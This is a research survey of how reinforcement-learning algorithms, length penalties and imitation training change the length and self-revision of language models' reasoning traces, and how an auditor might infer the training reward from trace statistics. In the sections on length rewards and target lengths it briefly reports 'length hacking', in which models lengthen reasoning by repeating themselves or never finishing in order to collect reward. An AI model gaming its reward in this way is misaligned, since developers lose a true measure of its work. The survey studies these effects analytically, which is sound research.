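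This argument compares values of the loss, but PPO can only change the probabilities of tokens. It can't lower its loss by lengthening a response it has already sampled. A better reason to expect the effect is that, with λ at 0.95, about 95% of the punishment falls on the last 60 tokens, which typically include the final answer and the token that ends the response. A model that fails repeatedly is therefore mainly learning not to end its response at that point.

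Fatemi and colleagues tested the prediction with four olympiad problems that a small distilled R1 model never solved in many attempts. Every response earned −0.5, so the reward did not distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The responses still got longer under PPO, and the loss fell as their length increased.

They also trained the model with GRPO on four problems it could not solve, and the responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, which left only the drift penalty, and the researchers think this penalty is smaller for short responses. In each experiment, every attempt received the same reward, yet the traces grew longer under the first algorithm and almost disappeared under GRPO.

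By contrast, PPO training on problems that the model can sometimes solve shortens its responses. Fatemi and colleagues trained two distilled R1 models on eight problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −0.5, and a response without an answer in the required box −1. On MATH-500, a test set of 500 such problems, the smaller model's average response fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 81.0%. The larger model's average response fell from 3,718 tokens to 2,041. On science and engineering questions, which were not part of the training, the smaller model's average response fell from 2,597 tokens to 821, while its accuracy rose from 40.6% to 53.1%.

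The researchers picked checkpoints with short responses, so these figures probably overstate the typical effect. Still, an auditor who saw a model's traces shrink by more than half would very likely suspect a length penalty, even though these models were trained without one. Starting length also matters, because these models had learned to write thousands of tokens by imitating R1 and so had plenty to cut, whereas the base models in the Dr. GRPO and Countdown experiments did not.

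### Other runs in which traces shortened

GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a variant of GRPO that can shorten traces through its clipping rule. Both algorithms exclude text from the update if its probability has already moved too far since the model sampled it. GRPO applies this rule to single tokens and GSPO to whole responses. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) used each algorithm to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, changing only the loss function. Responses grew under GRPO and gradually shrank under GSPO.

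The researchers attribute the shrinkage to GSPO discarding more wrong responses than right ones under the clipping limits that developers commonly use. GSPO also divides by length, which favors short right responses and long wrong ones. With more of the wrong responses discarded, the preference for short right ones would outweigh the preference for long wrong ones. This is plausible, but their comparison of the two algorithms doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The shrinkage also depended on the questions, since responses under GSPO grew when the researchers added harder mathematics problems to the training data.

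LUSPO multiplies each response's contribution by its length, which cancels GSPO's division by length. On held-out problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 2,611 tokens after training with GSPO and 3,940 with LUSPO. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 6,757 and 11,014. The reward in both conditions included the same penalty for responses close to the token limit, but the penalty started only at 28,672 tokens, so it probably explains little of the difference.

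Dr. GRPO and LUSPO make nearly the same correction, which is to cancel the loss's division by trace length, but the effects on length were opposite. Traces were shorter under Dr. GRPO than under GRPO, and longer under LUSPO than under GSPO. So even an auditor who knew that a loss divided by length couldn't tell whether the division had made the traces longer or shorter.

Ordinary engineering choices can reverse the trend too. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by generating responses to 512 prompts at a time and updating the model on 32 prompts at a time. By the last update on each set of 512, the model was learning from responses written by a noticeably older version of itself. Its responses became shorter and its test scores fell. When they kept the same reward but used 64 prompts for both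 steps, responses grew throughout training and scores held steady.

Shorter traces don't always go with worse performance, as they did in that case. Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The reward depended only on the answer and the format. In the main run, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 training steps, and accuracy rose sharply. The researchers also compared two other runs that used the same algorithm and base model. In one, accuracy rose while responses got slightly shorter. In the other, responses kept getting longer but performance didn't improve. The comparison shows that a model can learn to reason better without writing more, but it can't identify the cause of the difference, because the runs differed in both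 their training settings and the difficulty of their puzzles.

On some tasks, the trace may nearly disappear when only correct answers are rewarded. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. They say their method avoids both "degenerate collapse" and "unbounded growth" in reasoning length. They attribute the growth to rubrics, lists of criteria that a grading model applies to the trace, because a longer trace can satisfy more of them. Collapse is the expected result of rewarding only correct answers. Many questions about sounds need only accurate hearing, and Yu and colleagues note that extra reasoning on these raises the risk of hallucination. If long traces are wrong more often, a reward for correct answers favours short ones. A format rule that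 only checks for the markers around the reasoning does little to prevent this, since a trace of a few words would pass.

### Which length statistics are informative

Mean length is poor evidence about the reward because it also depends on the loss formula, the token limit and the difficulty of the training problems. Rewarding only right answers has made traces grow in some cases and collapse in others. Difficulty is especially hard for an outsider to assess because it depends on the model. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets, and found that only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other had both right and wrong answers. On the rest, the reward provides no training signal under GRPO. Even an auditor who had the training problems would need the original model to work out which of them had any influence on length.

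The gap between right and wrong responses is more informative. Nohara and colleagues define it as

(mean length of right responses − mean length of wrong responses) / mean length of all responses

A negative gap means wrong responses are longer. An auditor can calculate the gap with only token counts and questions with known answers, so OpenAI's customers could do so without seeing any reasoning if they kept the reasoning setting fixed.

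Nohara and colleagues tracked the gap while training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with several loss formulas, and it became large and negative under two of them, GRPO and DRPO. Both divide by each response's length, but DRPO also has a built-in preference for short correct answers. Comparing GRPO with DAPO is more informative because the two used the same reward. DAPO adds up the token losses from all the responses in a group and divides by the total number of tokens, so every token counts equally, and the gap did not become large and negative under it. The gap therefore seems to be better evidence of the loss formula than of the reward.

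An auditor could still miss the division by length in a model whose response lengths varied less at the start of training. The lengths of Qwen3-1.7B-Base's responses to a single prompt initially had a standard deviation 1.10 times their mean, which made the weights in GRPO's loss very unequal. The ratio was 0.45 for a distilled R1 model, which GRPO trained without trouble. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the loss didn't divide by length.

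A large gap can also appear without any such loss. Fatemi and colleagues measured the responses of the smaller distilled R1 model before they trained it further, when it had learned only by imitation. On MATH-500, its right answers averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519, a gap of −1.64. On AIME 2024, the averages were 7,462 and 14,269, a gap of −0.56. The same model can evidently have very different gaps on different tests.

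Some of this comes from pooling easy and hard problems. Suppose a model always writes 100 tokens on an easy problem, which it gets right 90% of the time, and 400 on a hard one, which it gets right 10% of the time. Right and wrong answers to the same problem are equally long, but if the model attempts both problems equally often, right answers average 130 tokens and wrong ones 370, a gap of −0.96. Sampling each problem many times and calculating the gap within each problem removes this effect.

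An auditor who also had the reference model could measure how much training had changed the gap on each problem. A much more negative gap after training would suggest that the loss was divided by response length. But developers can use that loss with any reward, and Liu, Chen and colleagues note that their analysis of the bias also applies to process rewards.

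## The marks of length penalties

Length penalties differ in which responses they penalize and by how much, so in theory each should produce its own pattern of lengths. But in experiments, the same penalty has mainly shortened one model's traces on easy problems and another's on hard problems.

### Five penalties and the lengths they predict

In the formulas below, c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of tokens. The predictions assume the idealised training described earlier, which multiplies each trace's probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). They are untested except where an experiment is named.

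The simplest version charges for every token:

r = c − λL

Among equally correct responses to one problem, training multiplies the probability of length L by a factor proportional to e^(−λL/β). If the lengths are normally distributed with standard deviation s, their mean falls by λs²/β and their spread stays the same. If λ/β is 0.0005, the mean for an easy problem with 1,000-token traces on average and an s of 300 falls by 45 tokens, or 4.5%. The mean for a hard problem with 6,000-token traces on average and an s of 1,800 falls by 1,620 tokens, or 27%. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the reduction proportional to s instead of s² when every attempt is right, so both means should fall by about the same percentage.

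This version also applies the length penalty to wrong answers. On a problem that the model never solves, the shortest wrong answer gets the highest reward, so the model learns to give up quickly. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) combined a penalty of up to 1 point with an accuracy reward weighted at 2 or 5 points. In both runs, accuracy fell to zero and the outputs became short and broken. The paper attributes this to penalizing tokens that the reasoning needed, but rewarding short wrong answers may also have contributed.

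Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette proposed a penalty that applies only to right answers. Nohara and colleagues write it as

r = c × (1 − α S((L − m)/s))

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same problem, and S is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With α at 0.1, a correct answer gets a reward of at least 0.9 at any length, so it always scores higher than a wrong one. The formula measures length in units of s, so it should shorten traces by the same percentage on easy and hard problems if s grows in proportion to m. Wrong answers get no reward at any length, so traces on problems the model never solves should stay long.

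A third version charges only for tokens beyond a threshold L₀:

r = c − λ max(0, (L − L₀)/(L_max − L₀))

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this penalty as part of DAPO, with L_max as the token limit. The penalty doesn't change the relative odds of equally correct traces shorter than L₀, so the length distribution should look much as it did before up to L₀ and thin out quickly beyond it. A bump just below L₀ would require another cause, such as the model learning to finish as it approaches the threshold. If the threshold is very high, like the 28,672 tokens in the LUSPO experiments, traces on ordinary questions would show no sign of the penalty.

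The developer can also state a target of n tokens in the prompt and charge for missing it:

r = c − η|n − L|

*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for L1, a method that penalizes traces for missing a requested length. The prompt includes "Think for n tokens", with n between 128 and 10,000. The penalty per token, η, is 0.0003, so missing the target by 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3 points. Lengths should cluster around the requested number on both easy and hard problems, which an auditor can check by requesting several lengths. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model can also reach a target by repeating itself.

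Finally, the charge can depend on difficulty. In a method called ALP it is

r = c − λL max(p, 1/G)

where p is the share of the G attempts that were right. With 16 attempts, each token costs 16 times as much on a problem the model always solves as on one it never solves. Another method, ASRR, applies its penalty only if the model gets about three quarters of its attempts right. The obvious prediction is that traces shrink on easy problems and keep their length on hard ones.

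### Penalties on easy problems also shorten hard ones

Wu and colleagues compared four rewards for training Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 40,000 mathematics problems. The first, used with GRPO, rewarded only right answers. Two others added a length penalty, one from Arora and Zanette and one from ASRR. The fourth was their own method, CODA, which penalises long right answers on problems the model solves more than 75% of the time and gives a bonus to long right answers on problems it solves less than 25% of the time. In the table, GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and a reflective response contains at least one of 17 expressions such as "wait", "verify" and "re-check".

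| Reward | Tokens, GSM8K | Tokens, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2024 | Accuracy, AIME 2025 | Reflective responses, AIME | Reflective responses that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 825 | 8,077 | 29.6% | 22.1% | 94.6% | 22.7% |
| Arora and Zanette | 391 | 7,327 | 25.4% | 20.8% | 89.8% | 19.0% |
| ASRR | 326 | 6,745 | 26.7% | 18.8% | 86.9% | 16.3% |
| CODA | 311 | 8,023 | 29.6% | 22.9% | 93.8% | 22.9% |

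ASRR is supposed to avoid shortening traces on hard problems, but it shortened AIME traces more than Arora and Zanette's penalty, which doesn't depend on difficulty. CODA kept AIME traces long only because of its bonus. When Wu and colleagues removed the bonus, leaving only the penalty on easy problems, AIME 2024 responses averaged 6,548 tokens, 19% fewer than with no penalty. Brevity learned on easy problems evidently spread to hard ones, which isn't surprising, since the same network answers both.

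The prediction for Arora and Zanette's penalty failed too. Traces shrank by 53% on GSM8K but only 9% on AIME 2024. One possible reason is that the penalty applies only to correct answers, and the model gives few of them on hard problems.

Other researchers have tried the same penalty on models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, used PPO, and Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, included the penalty as one of their baselines. The changes in mean length look very different from one experiment to the next:

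| Source | Starting model | Compared with | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Training without the penalty | −53% | −21% | −9% |
| Liu, Cao and colleagues | Distilled R1, 1.5B | Training without the penalty | −12% | −14% | −17% |
| Yu, Gao and colleagues | Distilled R1, 1.5B | Model before training | −47% | −61% | −56% |
| Yu, Gao and colleagues | Distilled R1, 7B | Model before training | +25% | −34% | −39% |

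The second row is close to the equal percentages that the formula predicts, and the last row is roughly the reverse of the first. The experiments used different algorithms and training problems as well as different starting models. The last two rows also combine the effect of the penalty with that of reinforcement learning in general, which can be large. In Liu, Cao and colleagues' experiment, PPO without a penalty cut the small model's GSM8K responses from 2,025 tokens to 1,310. An auditor who has only the finished model and its reference model can likewise measure only the combined effect, which is less informative.

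A length reward can also leave almost no mark. *The Halt Vector* (2026) gave each problem a token budget, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of that problem's correct answers. On stored responses, this reward clearly favoured short correct answers. But the model's traces on AMC, an easier American competition, were only 0.3% shorter after training with this reward.

### Accuracy and agreement between attempts

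Both length penalties in the CODA experiment lowered AIME accuracy, but such a drop isn't a reliable sign of a penalty. Each AIME figure in the table comes from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so the gap between 29.6% and 25.4% is ten correct answers out of 240.

In other experiments, penalties have raised accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained families of models with penalties of different strengths, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens under ALP, compared with 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens and no penalty. On a distilled R1 model, accuracy peaked in this way under ALP, DRPO and the penalty from Arora and Zanette, so the relation between accuracy and length is weak evidence of which penalty a developer chose.

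They also measured how often repeated attempts at a problem gave the same answer. As traces got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often. A moderate length penalty can therefore make a model's answers more consistent. In most of the settings they show in detail, very short traces also gave inconsistent answers, so inconsistency alone could mean that traces are too long or too short.

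Comparing checkpoints could show when a penalty starts to remove useful reasoning. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) tracked the correlation between length and correctness under penalties of three strengths. Early in training, shorter responses were more likely to be correct, so there was redundant text to remove. This advantage weakened later, which the paper interprets as a drift from cutting redundancy towards leaving too little reasoning.

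### A penalty on the word "wait"

Yu, Gao and colleagues penalised signs of reflection directly. Their method, ARLCP, counts 13 expressions, including "wait", "hmm", "check" and "but", and uses the reward

r = c × (1 − α₁ S(reflection words) − α₂ S(L))

The reward standardises both quantities against the correct responses to the same problem, as Arora and Zanette's penalty does. The weight α₁ is 0.05 for a trace with up to 40 reflection words, 0.10 for one with 41 to 80, and 0.15 for one with more than 80. The weight α₂ is 0.2 minus α₁, so the reward puts more weight on reflection as a trace contains more of it.

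ARLCP shortened the 1.5B distilled model's responses by 53% on average over five benchmarks and raised accuracy by 5.8 points. With only the reflection penalty, responses shrank by 30% and accuracy still rose by 5.6 points. With only a length penalty, they shrank by 58% and accuracy rose by 1.4 points. So most of the accuracy gain came from discouraging reflection words, although that penalty removed far less text than the length penalty did.

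The algorithm also mattered. These results come from RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With GRPO, the same reward shortened responses by 65% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

To detect a penalty on reflection words, an auditor should count those words per thousand tokens. Any penalty that shortens the trace will probably lower their total, but a penalty on the words themselves should also lower their rate. In the paper's one worked example, the original 7B model used 115 reflection words in 9,713 tokens and the ARLCP model used 8 in 1,479, so the rate fell from about 12 per thousand to 5. Yu, Gao and colleagues don't give this rate for the model trained with only a length penalty, so we can't tell whether a length penalty alone would lower it as much. A model could also learn to reflect in words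 that aren't on the list.

The reflection ratio in the CODA experiment is a weaker measure, because it counts a response as reflective if "wait" appears even once in thousands of tokens. Shorter responses are less likely to contain one, which might explain the whole fall from 94.6% to 86.9%. A missing "wait" also doesn't imply poor reasoning. If the accuracy and reflection figures come from the same responses, the 5% of GRPO responses without a reflection word were right about 80% of the time, probably because they were on the easier problems.

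### Rewards for longer traces

Some researchers have rewarded length in the hope of getting better reasoning. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried

r = L/L_max + (1 if right, −1 if wrong)

This formula always gives a right answer a higher reward than a wrong one. But if cut-off responses count as wrong, then on a problem the model can't solve, a response that stops after a tenth of the available tokens gets −0.9, while one that runs to the limit gets 0. The model therefore maximizes its reward on such problems by never finishing. In the experiment, responses grew longer, a smaller share of them finished, and accuracy suffered.

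Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding up to 20 uses of words such as "wait" and "however". This lengthened responses too, but without the same loss of accuracy. A high count of such words could therefore come from a direct reward for them.

CODA's bonus avoids the problem by applying only to correct answers. When Wu and colleagues extended it to incorrect ones, responses on AIME 2025 became much longer but no more accurate. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes similar "length hacking", in which models lengthen their reasoning on hard questions by repeating themselves. An auditor who suspects a reward for length should therefore look for repetition and unfinished responses on the problems a model fails.

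### Separating penalties from other causes

Short traces can also come from imitation, a token limit or the choice of training problems. Imitation had little effect in the one direct comparison here. When Yu, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the distilled models on the two shortest correct responses they had sampled for each problem, responses became only 2% to 3% shorter. Training on the traces of a much terser model could presumably shorten them more.

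An auditor can look for signs of imitation training by asking the model to skip its reasoning. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) cites studies in which models trained by imitation consistently complied, while those trained by reinforcement learning often kept reasoning. Many models have had both kinds of training, so the response is only a hint.

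A token limit and easy training problems can together imitate the effect of a strong length penalty. In *Shorter but not Worse*, Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 with a reward for right answers only, a limit of about 16,000 tokens and a large share of moderately easy problems. After a second stage on harder problems, its responses on AIME 2025 had fallen from 21,090 tokens to 9,368, while those on GSM-Plus, a set of simple word problems, had grown by 6%. These lengths alone could easily be mistaken for those in the last row of the second table, where a penalty was used.

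Bounhar and colleagues attribute the shorter responses to the easy problems, but the token limit may have caused much of the shortening. More than 15% of responses hit the limit early in training, and the researchers report no run that varied the limit and the mix of problems separately. In a comparison by Mu and colleagues, a small token limit shortened responses only marginally, while a reward for brevity on easy problems shortened them a lot. The effect of a limit probably depends on how many traces reach it.

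Problems that the reference model always solves, well within any plausible token limit, are the most useful for telling these causes apart. Under GRPO, such problems have no effect on training if only right answers are rewarded, but a length penalty still favours the shorter attempts. An auditor with both sets of weights could take many right responses to one such problem and check whether the log ratio falls as length increases. A clear fall would be evidence for a penalty rather than a token limit or easy training problems, though imitation of short examples could also cause it. A small fall would be weak evidence, because brevity can also spread from other problems, as it did with CODA. None of the experiments above included this test.

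Auditors can also vary the token budget. A model trained under a token limit should gain little accuracy from a budget above that limit, while a model penalized for every token has no particular budget at which the gains should stop. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) stopped several models' reasoning after a fixed number of tokens. ThinkPrune, which trains with a token limit, struggled on hard problems even with more tokens. L1, trained to meet stated budgets, did best when the budget was extremely tight. Models trained with penalties based on comparing responses within a group also did well on small budgets.

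Such tests need to count unfinished responses separately from wrong ones. In a comparison of two efficiency methods, *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that 36% and 38% of questions had no finished response within 8,192 tokens. At that budget, a low score may only mean that the model reached the token limit before finishing.

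## Revision and branching in models trained by reward and by imitation

Two traces of the same length can be organised differently. In one, the model may work straight through a problem, while in another it tries three approaches, abandons two and checks the third. A revision is any point where the model checks, abandons or corrects earlier work. How often a model revises is an attractive statistic for an auditor because developers seldom reward revision directly, so a model that revises a lot may have learned that revising leads to right answers.

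A model that often revises its reasoning may have copied the habit from the traces it was trained on. In the experiments below, rewarding right answers left the total amount of revision unchanged in one model and raised it modestly in another. The same reward widened the search on some tasks and narrowed it on others. Imitation had a much larger effect in the one study that compared it directly with reward. The amount of revision is therefore probably better evidence of which traces a model imitated than of which reward its developer used.

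### Three ways to measure revision

The easiest way to measure revision is to count words and phrases, but the lists vary a lot. The penalty on reflection words in the previous section counted "but", which often involves no revision. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used 13 patterns for openly corrective phrases such as "Wait, no" and "Let me recalculate", and left out "Hmm" and "Actually". Such counts are reproducible, but a strict list misses corrections that are worded differently and a loose one picks up filler. Two models that revise equally often can therefore get different counts because of their phrasing.

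A language model can instead split the trace into steps and label each one. *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort steps into eight categories. These included verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach) and non-productive steps (only repeating what the trace has already established). This method can catch revision in any wording, but the labelling model makes mistakes.

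Woodward and colleagues had several problems when they tried to classify the errors in their traces. Given a whole trace of more than 10,000 tokens, the labelling model often attributed the final wrong answer to an abandoned attempt. Labelling line by line didn't work either, because one logical step can take several lines and one line can contain several steps. With a long list of labels, models often changed labels between runs, and human experts often found both labels equally valid. The researchers ended up with only four kinds of error.

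The third method, *ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), turns the trace into a tree in which each node is a partial solution, linked to the one it builds on. A second layer records the order in which the trace visits the nodes and labels each move as calculation, verification or backtracking. An auditor can then measure how many different solutions the trace contains, how far apart they are, and how much reasoning follows a correct one.

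A short invented trace for the Game of 24 illustrates how the methods differ. In this game the player combines four numbers, here 4, 7, 8 and 8, to make 24.

| Text | Uses of "wait" | Step label | Move in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try 8 × 4 = 32, then 32 − 7 = 25 and 25 − 8 = 17. | 0 | Forward reasoning | Down three levels, to 17 |
| 17 is no use, so start again from the four numbers. | 0 | Backtracking | Back to the top |
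| 8 ÷ 8 = 1, then 7 − 1 = 6. | 0 | Forward reasoning | Down two levels on a new branch |
| 6 × 4 = 24. | 0 | Forward reasoning | Down one level, to 24 |
| Wait, does that use every number once? 8, 8, 7 and 4, yes. | 1 | Verification | To the top and back |

The word count detects one revision but misses the change of approach. The stricter patterns would probably match nothing, since the trace contains no explicit admission of a mistake. Step labels identify both revisions, though a labeller could just as easily have called the fourth line "final answer". Only the tree shows how different the two attempts were. The path from 17 to 24 goes three moves up and three down, a distance of six. If the second attempt had kept 8 × 4 and changed only what followed, the distance would have been four.

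The tree is also the hardest of the three to extract correctly. Zeng and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to build the trees, and human reviewers judged about 80% of them correct on MATH-500. On the Game of 24, the extracted trees scored about 0.94 out of 1 for similarity to hand-checked ones. But Gemini had also written the test traces from the trees, so they were probably easier to convert than ordinary traces.

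### How much revision varies within one model

Before comparing two models, an auditor needs to know how much revision varies from one answer to the next. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, sampled 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. The same model, with its reasoning mode off, then scored each line by how confidently it could be called a backtrack. The researchers counted bursts, which are runs of two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before.

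In one example, a trace that ends with a wrong answer, the model writes that an equation has no solution, then that a theorem guarantees one, and then that its earlier algebra may contain a mistake. Four consecutive lines score 60 or 70 and belong to the same burst.

If we count every line that scored at least 20, right answers had an average of 1.9 bursts on the 2024 problems and 2.3 on the 2025 problems, while wrong answers had 4.8 and 4.5. Wrong answers were also far longer, with a median of 14,898 words against 5,752 in 2024, so they had roughly as many bursts per word as right answers did. The clearest difference was in the last twentieth of the trace, where a line had a 4% to 5% chance of being a backtrack in a right answer and a 21% to 25% chance in a wrong one. At least 93% of right answers contained a backtrack at these thresholds, so some revision is normal. The first backtrack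 typically came earlier in right answers than in wrong ones.

A change in accuracy can therefore look like a change in style, as with the stock phrase discussed earlier. Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 75% while its right and wrong answers each keep the 2024 averages. Its overall average falls from 3.3 bursts to 2.6, a 22% drop. An auditor who compared only the overall averages might suspect a penalty on revision.

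Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi repeated the analysis with two other models and two other problem sets, and wrong answers had more bursts every time. The comparison between models is much less reliable, because each model labelled its own traces and the models used the scale differently. On right answers to the 2024 problems, Qwen3.5-9B had about 1.4 times as many bursts as Qwen3-8B when lines had to score at least 20, but nearly four times as many with a threshold of 50. Raising the threshold can increase the count because it removes weak backtracks that had joined several bursts into one. An auditor comparing models should at least use the same labeller for all of them and check it against human labels for each model, since a labeller may recognise one model's phrasing more easily than another's.

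### Reward and imitation on the same problems

Woodward and colleagues used both methods on copies of one model, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They wrote problems in quantum field theory whose answers a program could check. One copy trained on these problems with GRPO, earning 1 point for a solution that passed every test and 0 otherwise, with no length or drift penalty. A second copy learned by imitating correct answers that a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had written for the same problems. They then gave 80 new problems to the starting model and both trained copies, sampled 100 traces for each problem, and counted backtracks with their 13 patterns. The last row below shows each model's average number of backtracks divided by its average trace length.

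| | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 39.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |
| Tokens per trace | 7,148 | 7,136 | 8,361 |
| Backtracks per trace | 24.2 | 23.9 | 14.4 |
| Backtracks in right answers | 12.9 | 20.6 | 10.4 |
| Backtracks in wrong answers | 31.4 | 27.7 | 19.9 |
| Backtracks per 1,000 tokens | 3.4 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the overall averages, but it made backtracking less common in wrong answers and more common in right ones, and right answers lengthened from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens. Woodward and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned to put more effort, including useful self-correction, into problems it can solve.

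A more mundane explanation is that the model now solves some problems that had always produced long traces. Suppose training turned 14.7% of all attempts from wrong to right and changed nothing else, and that those attempts averaged 31.4 backtracks, the same as failures overall. The average for right answers would then have risen from 12.9 to 17.9, about two thirds of the observed increase. The same calculation accounts for nearly nine tenths of the increase in length. The rest could be a real change in behaviour, or the newly solved problems could have needed more backtracking than the average failure. Comparing right answers to the same problem before and after training would help settle this, but the published averages pool all 80 problems.

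Training by imitation changed backtracking much more than training by reward did. The rate of backtracking per token halved, and it fell in both right and wrong answers. A higher success rate doesn't explain the drop, because turning ordinary failures into successes would have raised the average for right answers.

The researchers attribute the longer traces to the model copying its teacher's wordiness. They don't explain the fall in backtracking, but their choice of examples probably contributed, because they kept only the teacher's traces that reached the right answer. If the teacher backtracks less in traces that reach right answers than in those that reach wrong ones, as Qwen3-8B does, this filter removes many of the traces with the most revision. A student can therefore learn to revise less even if its teacher revises a lot and nobody penalised revision.

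Some of the fall could also be an artefact of the word list. Woodward and colleagues checked their patterns by reading more than 400 traces from "both models", but they compared three models. If the imitating model learned new ways of correcting itself from its teacher, the patterns may have missed them.

A different teacher could have produced a different change. The researchers also trained models on traces from gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The gpt-oss-120B traces were much shorter and lacked the starting model's frequent reflection, while the Qwen3.5-122B-A10B traces were longer. The researchers report accuracy for the resulting models but no backtracking counts. Accuracy was lower with both teachers, at 50.4% and 47.3% respectively, although both teachers were better at the problems than Qwen3-30B-A3B. The researchers suspect that imitation works best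 when the teacher's style is close to the student's.

### Other effects of rewarding right answers

Training by reward sometimes changes a model's reasoning more than it did in the physics experiment. The software company ServiceNow trained its 15-billion-parameter Apriel-Reasoner with rewards for mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and calls to external functions. The starting model had learned from reasoning traces but had no earlier reinforcement learning, so the before-and-after comparison is cleaner than most. On AIME 2025, Pardinas and colleagues found that the share of steps with non-linear reasoning rose from about 11% to 17%. They count verification, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal as non-linear.

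| Share of steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Setting subgoals | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Working backwards | about 0% | 1.0% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% |

Half of the rise came from verification, and backtracking barely changed. If the model had only dropped some of its non-productive steps and kept everything else in proportion, backtracking would still have risen from 5.6% to 6.1% of the remaining steps, which accounts for part of its small increase.

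Here too, the apparent size of the change in backtracking depends on the unit of measurement. The two models used about the same number of steps per trace, but in right answers the trained model's steps were about 35% shorter. If the shares in the table also hold for right answers, backtracking became about 14% more common per step and about 75% more common per thousand tokens. The previous section suggested detecting a penalty on reflection words by counting them per thousand tokens, but shorter steps would tend to raise that count and hide the penalty.

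It is also unclear how much of the change came from rewarding right answers. The reward penalized responses within 2,000 tokens of the 16,000-token limit, though less heavily for right answers to hard problems. ServiceNow also used GSPO, the algorithm that shortened traces in the experiments on length. A penalty on long responses could produce much the same table by removing repetition and leaving verification in place.

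Branching is easier to measure cleanly in chess because nobody has to interpret the text. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games and then on chess puzzles. Each reasoning trace contained only moves and listed several possible continuations of the game. A program could merge continuations that began with the same moves into an exact tree. The models learned this format by imitation and were then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 if every move they played was right and 0 otherwise.

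In the two models examined closely, with 20 million and 50 million parameters, reinforcement learning increased the number of alternatives at each point in the trees, but the longest line stayed about the same length. The moves in the trees also got better and more often included the right one. The models still had difficulty finding continuations of more than five moves.

The reward had no term for width or depth. Considering another first move may have been the easier way for these models to find a right answer. The traces they imitated may also have limited the depth, since Shen and colleagues built those traces from continuations that a pretrained model proposed. The same reward might well have produced deeper trees if the models had imitated different traces.

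Whether search widens during training seems to depend on the task. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the Game of 24 and Qwen3-8B on MATH problems, both with the DAPO algorithm. On the Game of 24, the distance between successive attempts in a trace rose during training, so the model was trying more varied solutions. On MATH, the distance fell and a larger share of attempts were right. This makes sense because most MATH problems have only one or two workable approaches, while the Game of 24 requires trial and error. The models also differed in size, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Even so, an auditor who saw only the MATH model might have suspected a length penalty or a preference for tidy traces.

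### Habits the model started with

All of these models could revise before their reinforcement learning began. The physics model already backtracked 24 times per trace because it had learned from R1. An auditor who examined only the finished model could easily have attributed all of its backtracking to the physics reward, which had almost no effect on the total count.

A base model's existing habits can also influence the effect of the reward. Zeng and colleagues cite earlier research in which verification and backtracking in a base model helped reinforcement learning improve its reasoning. The reward can't strengthen checking in a model that never checks its work. The same reward could therefore produce very different amounts of revision in different base models.

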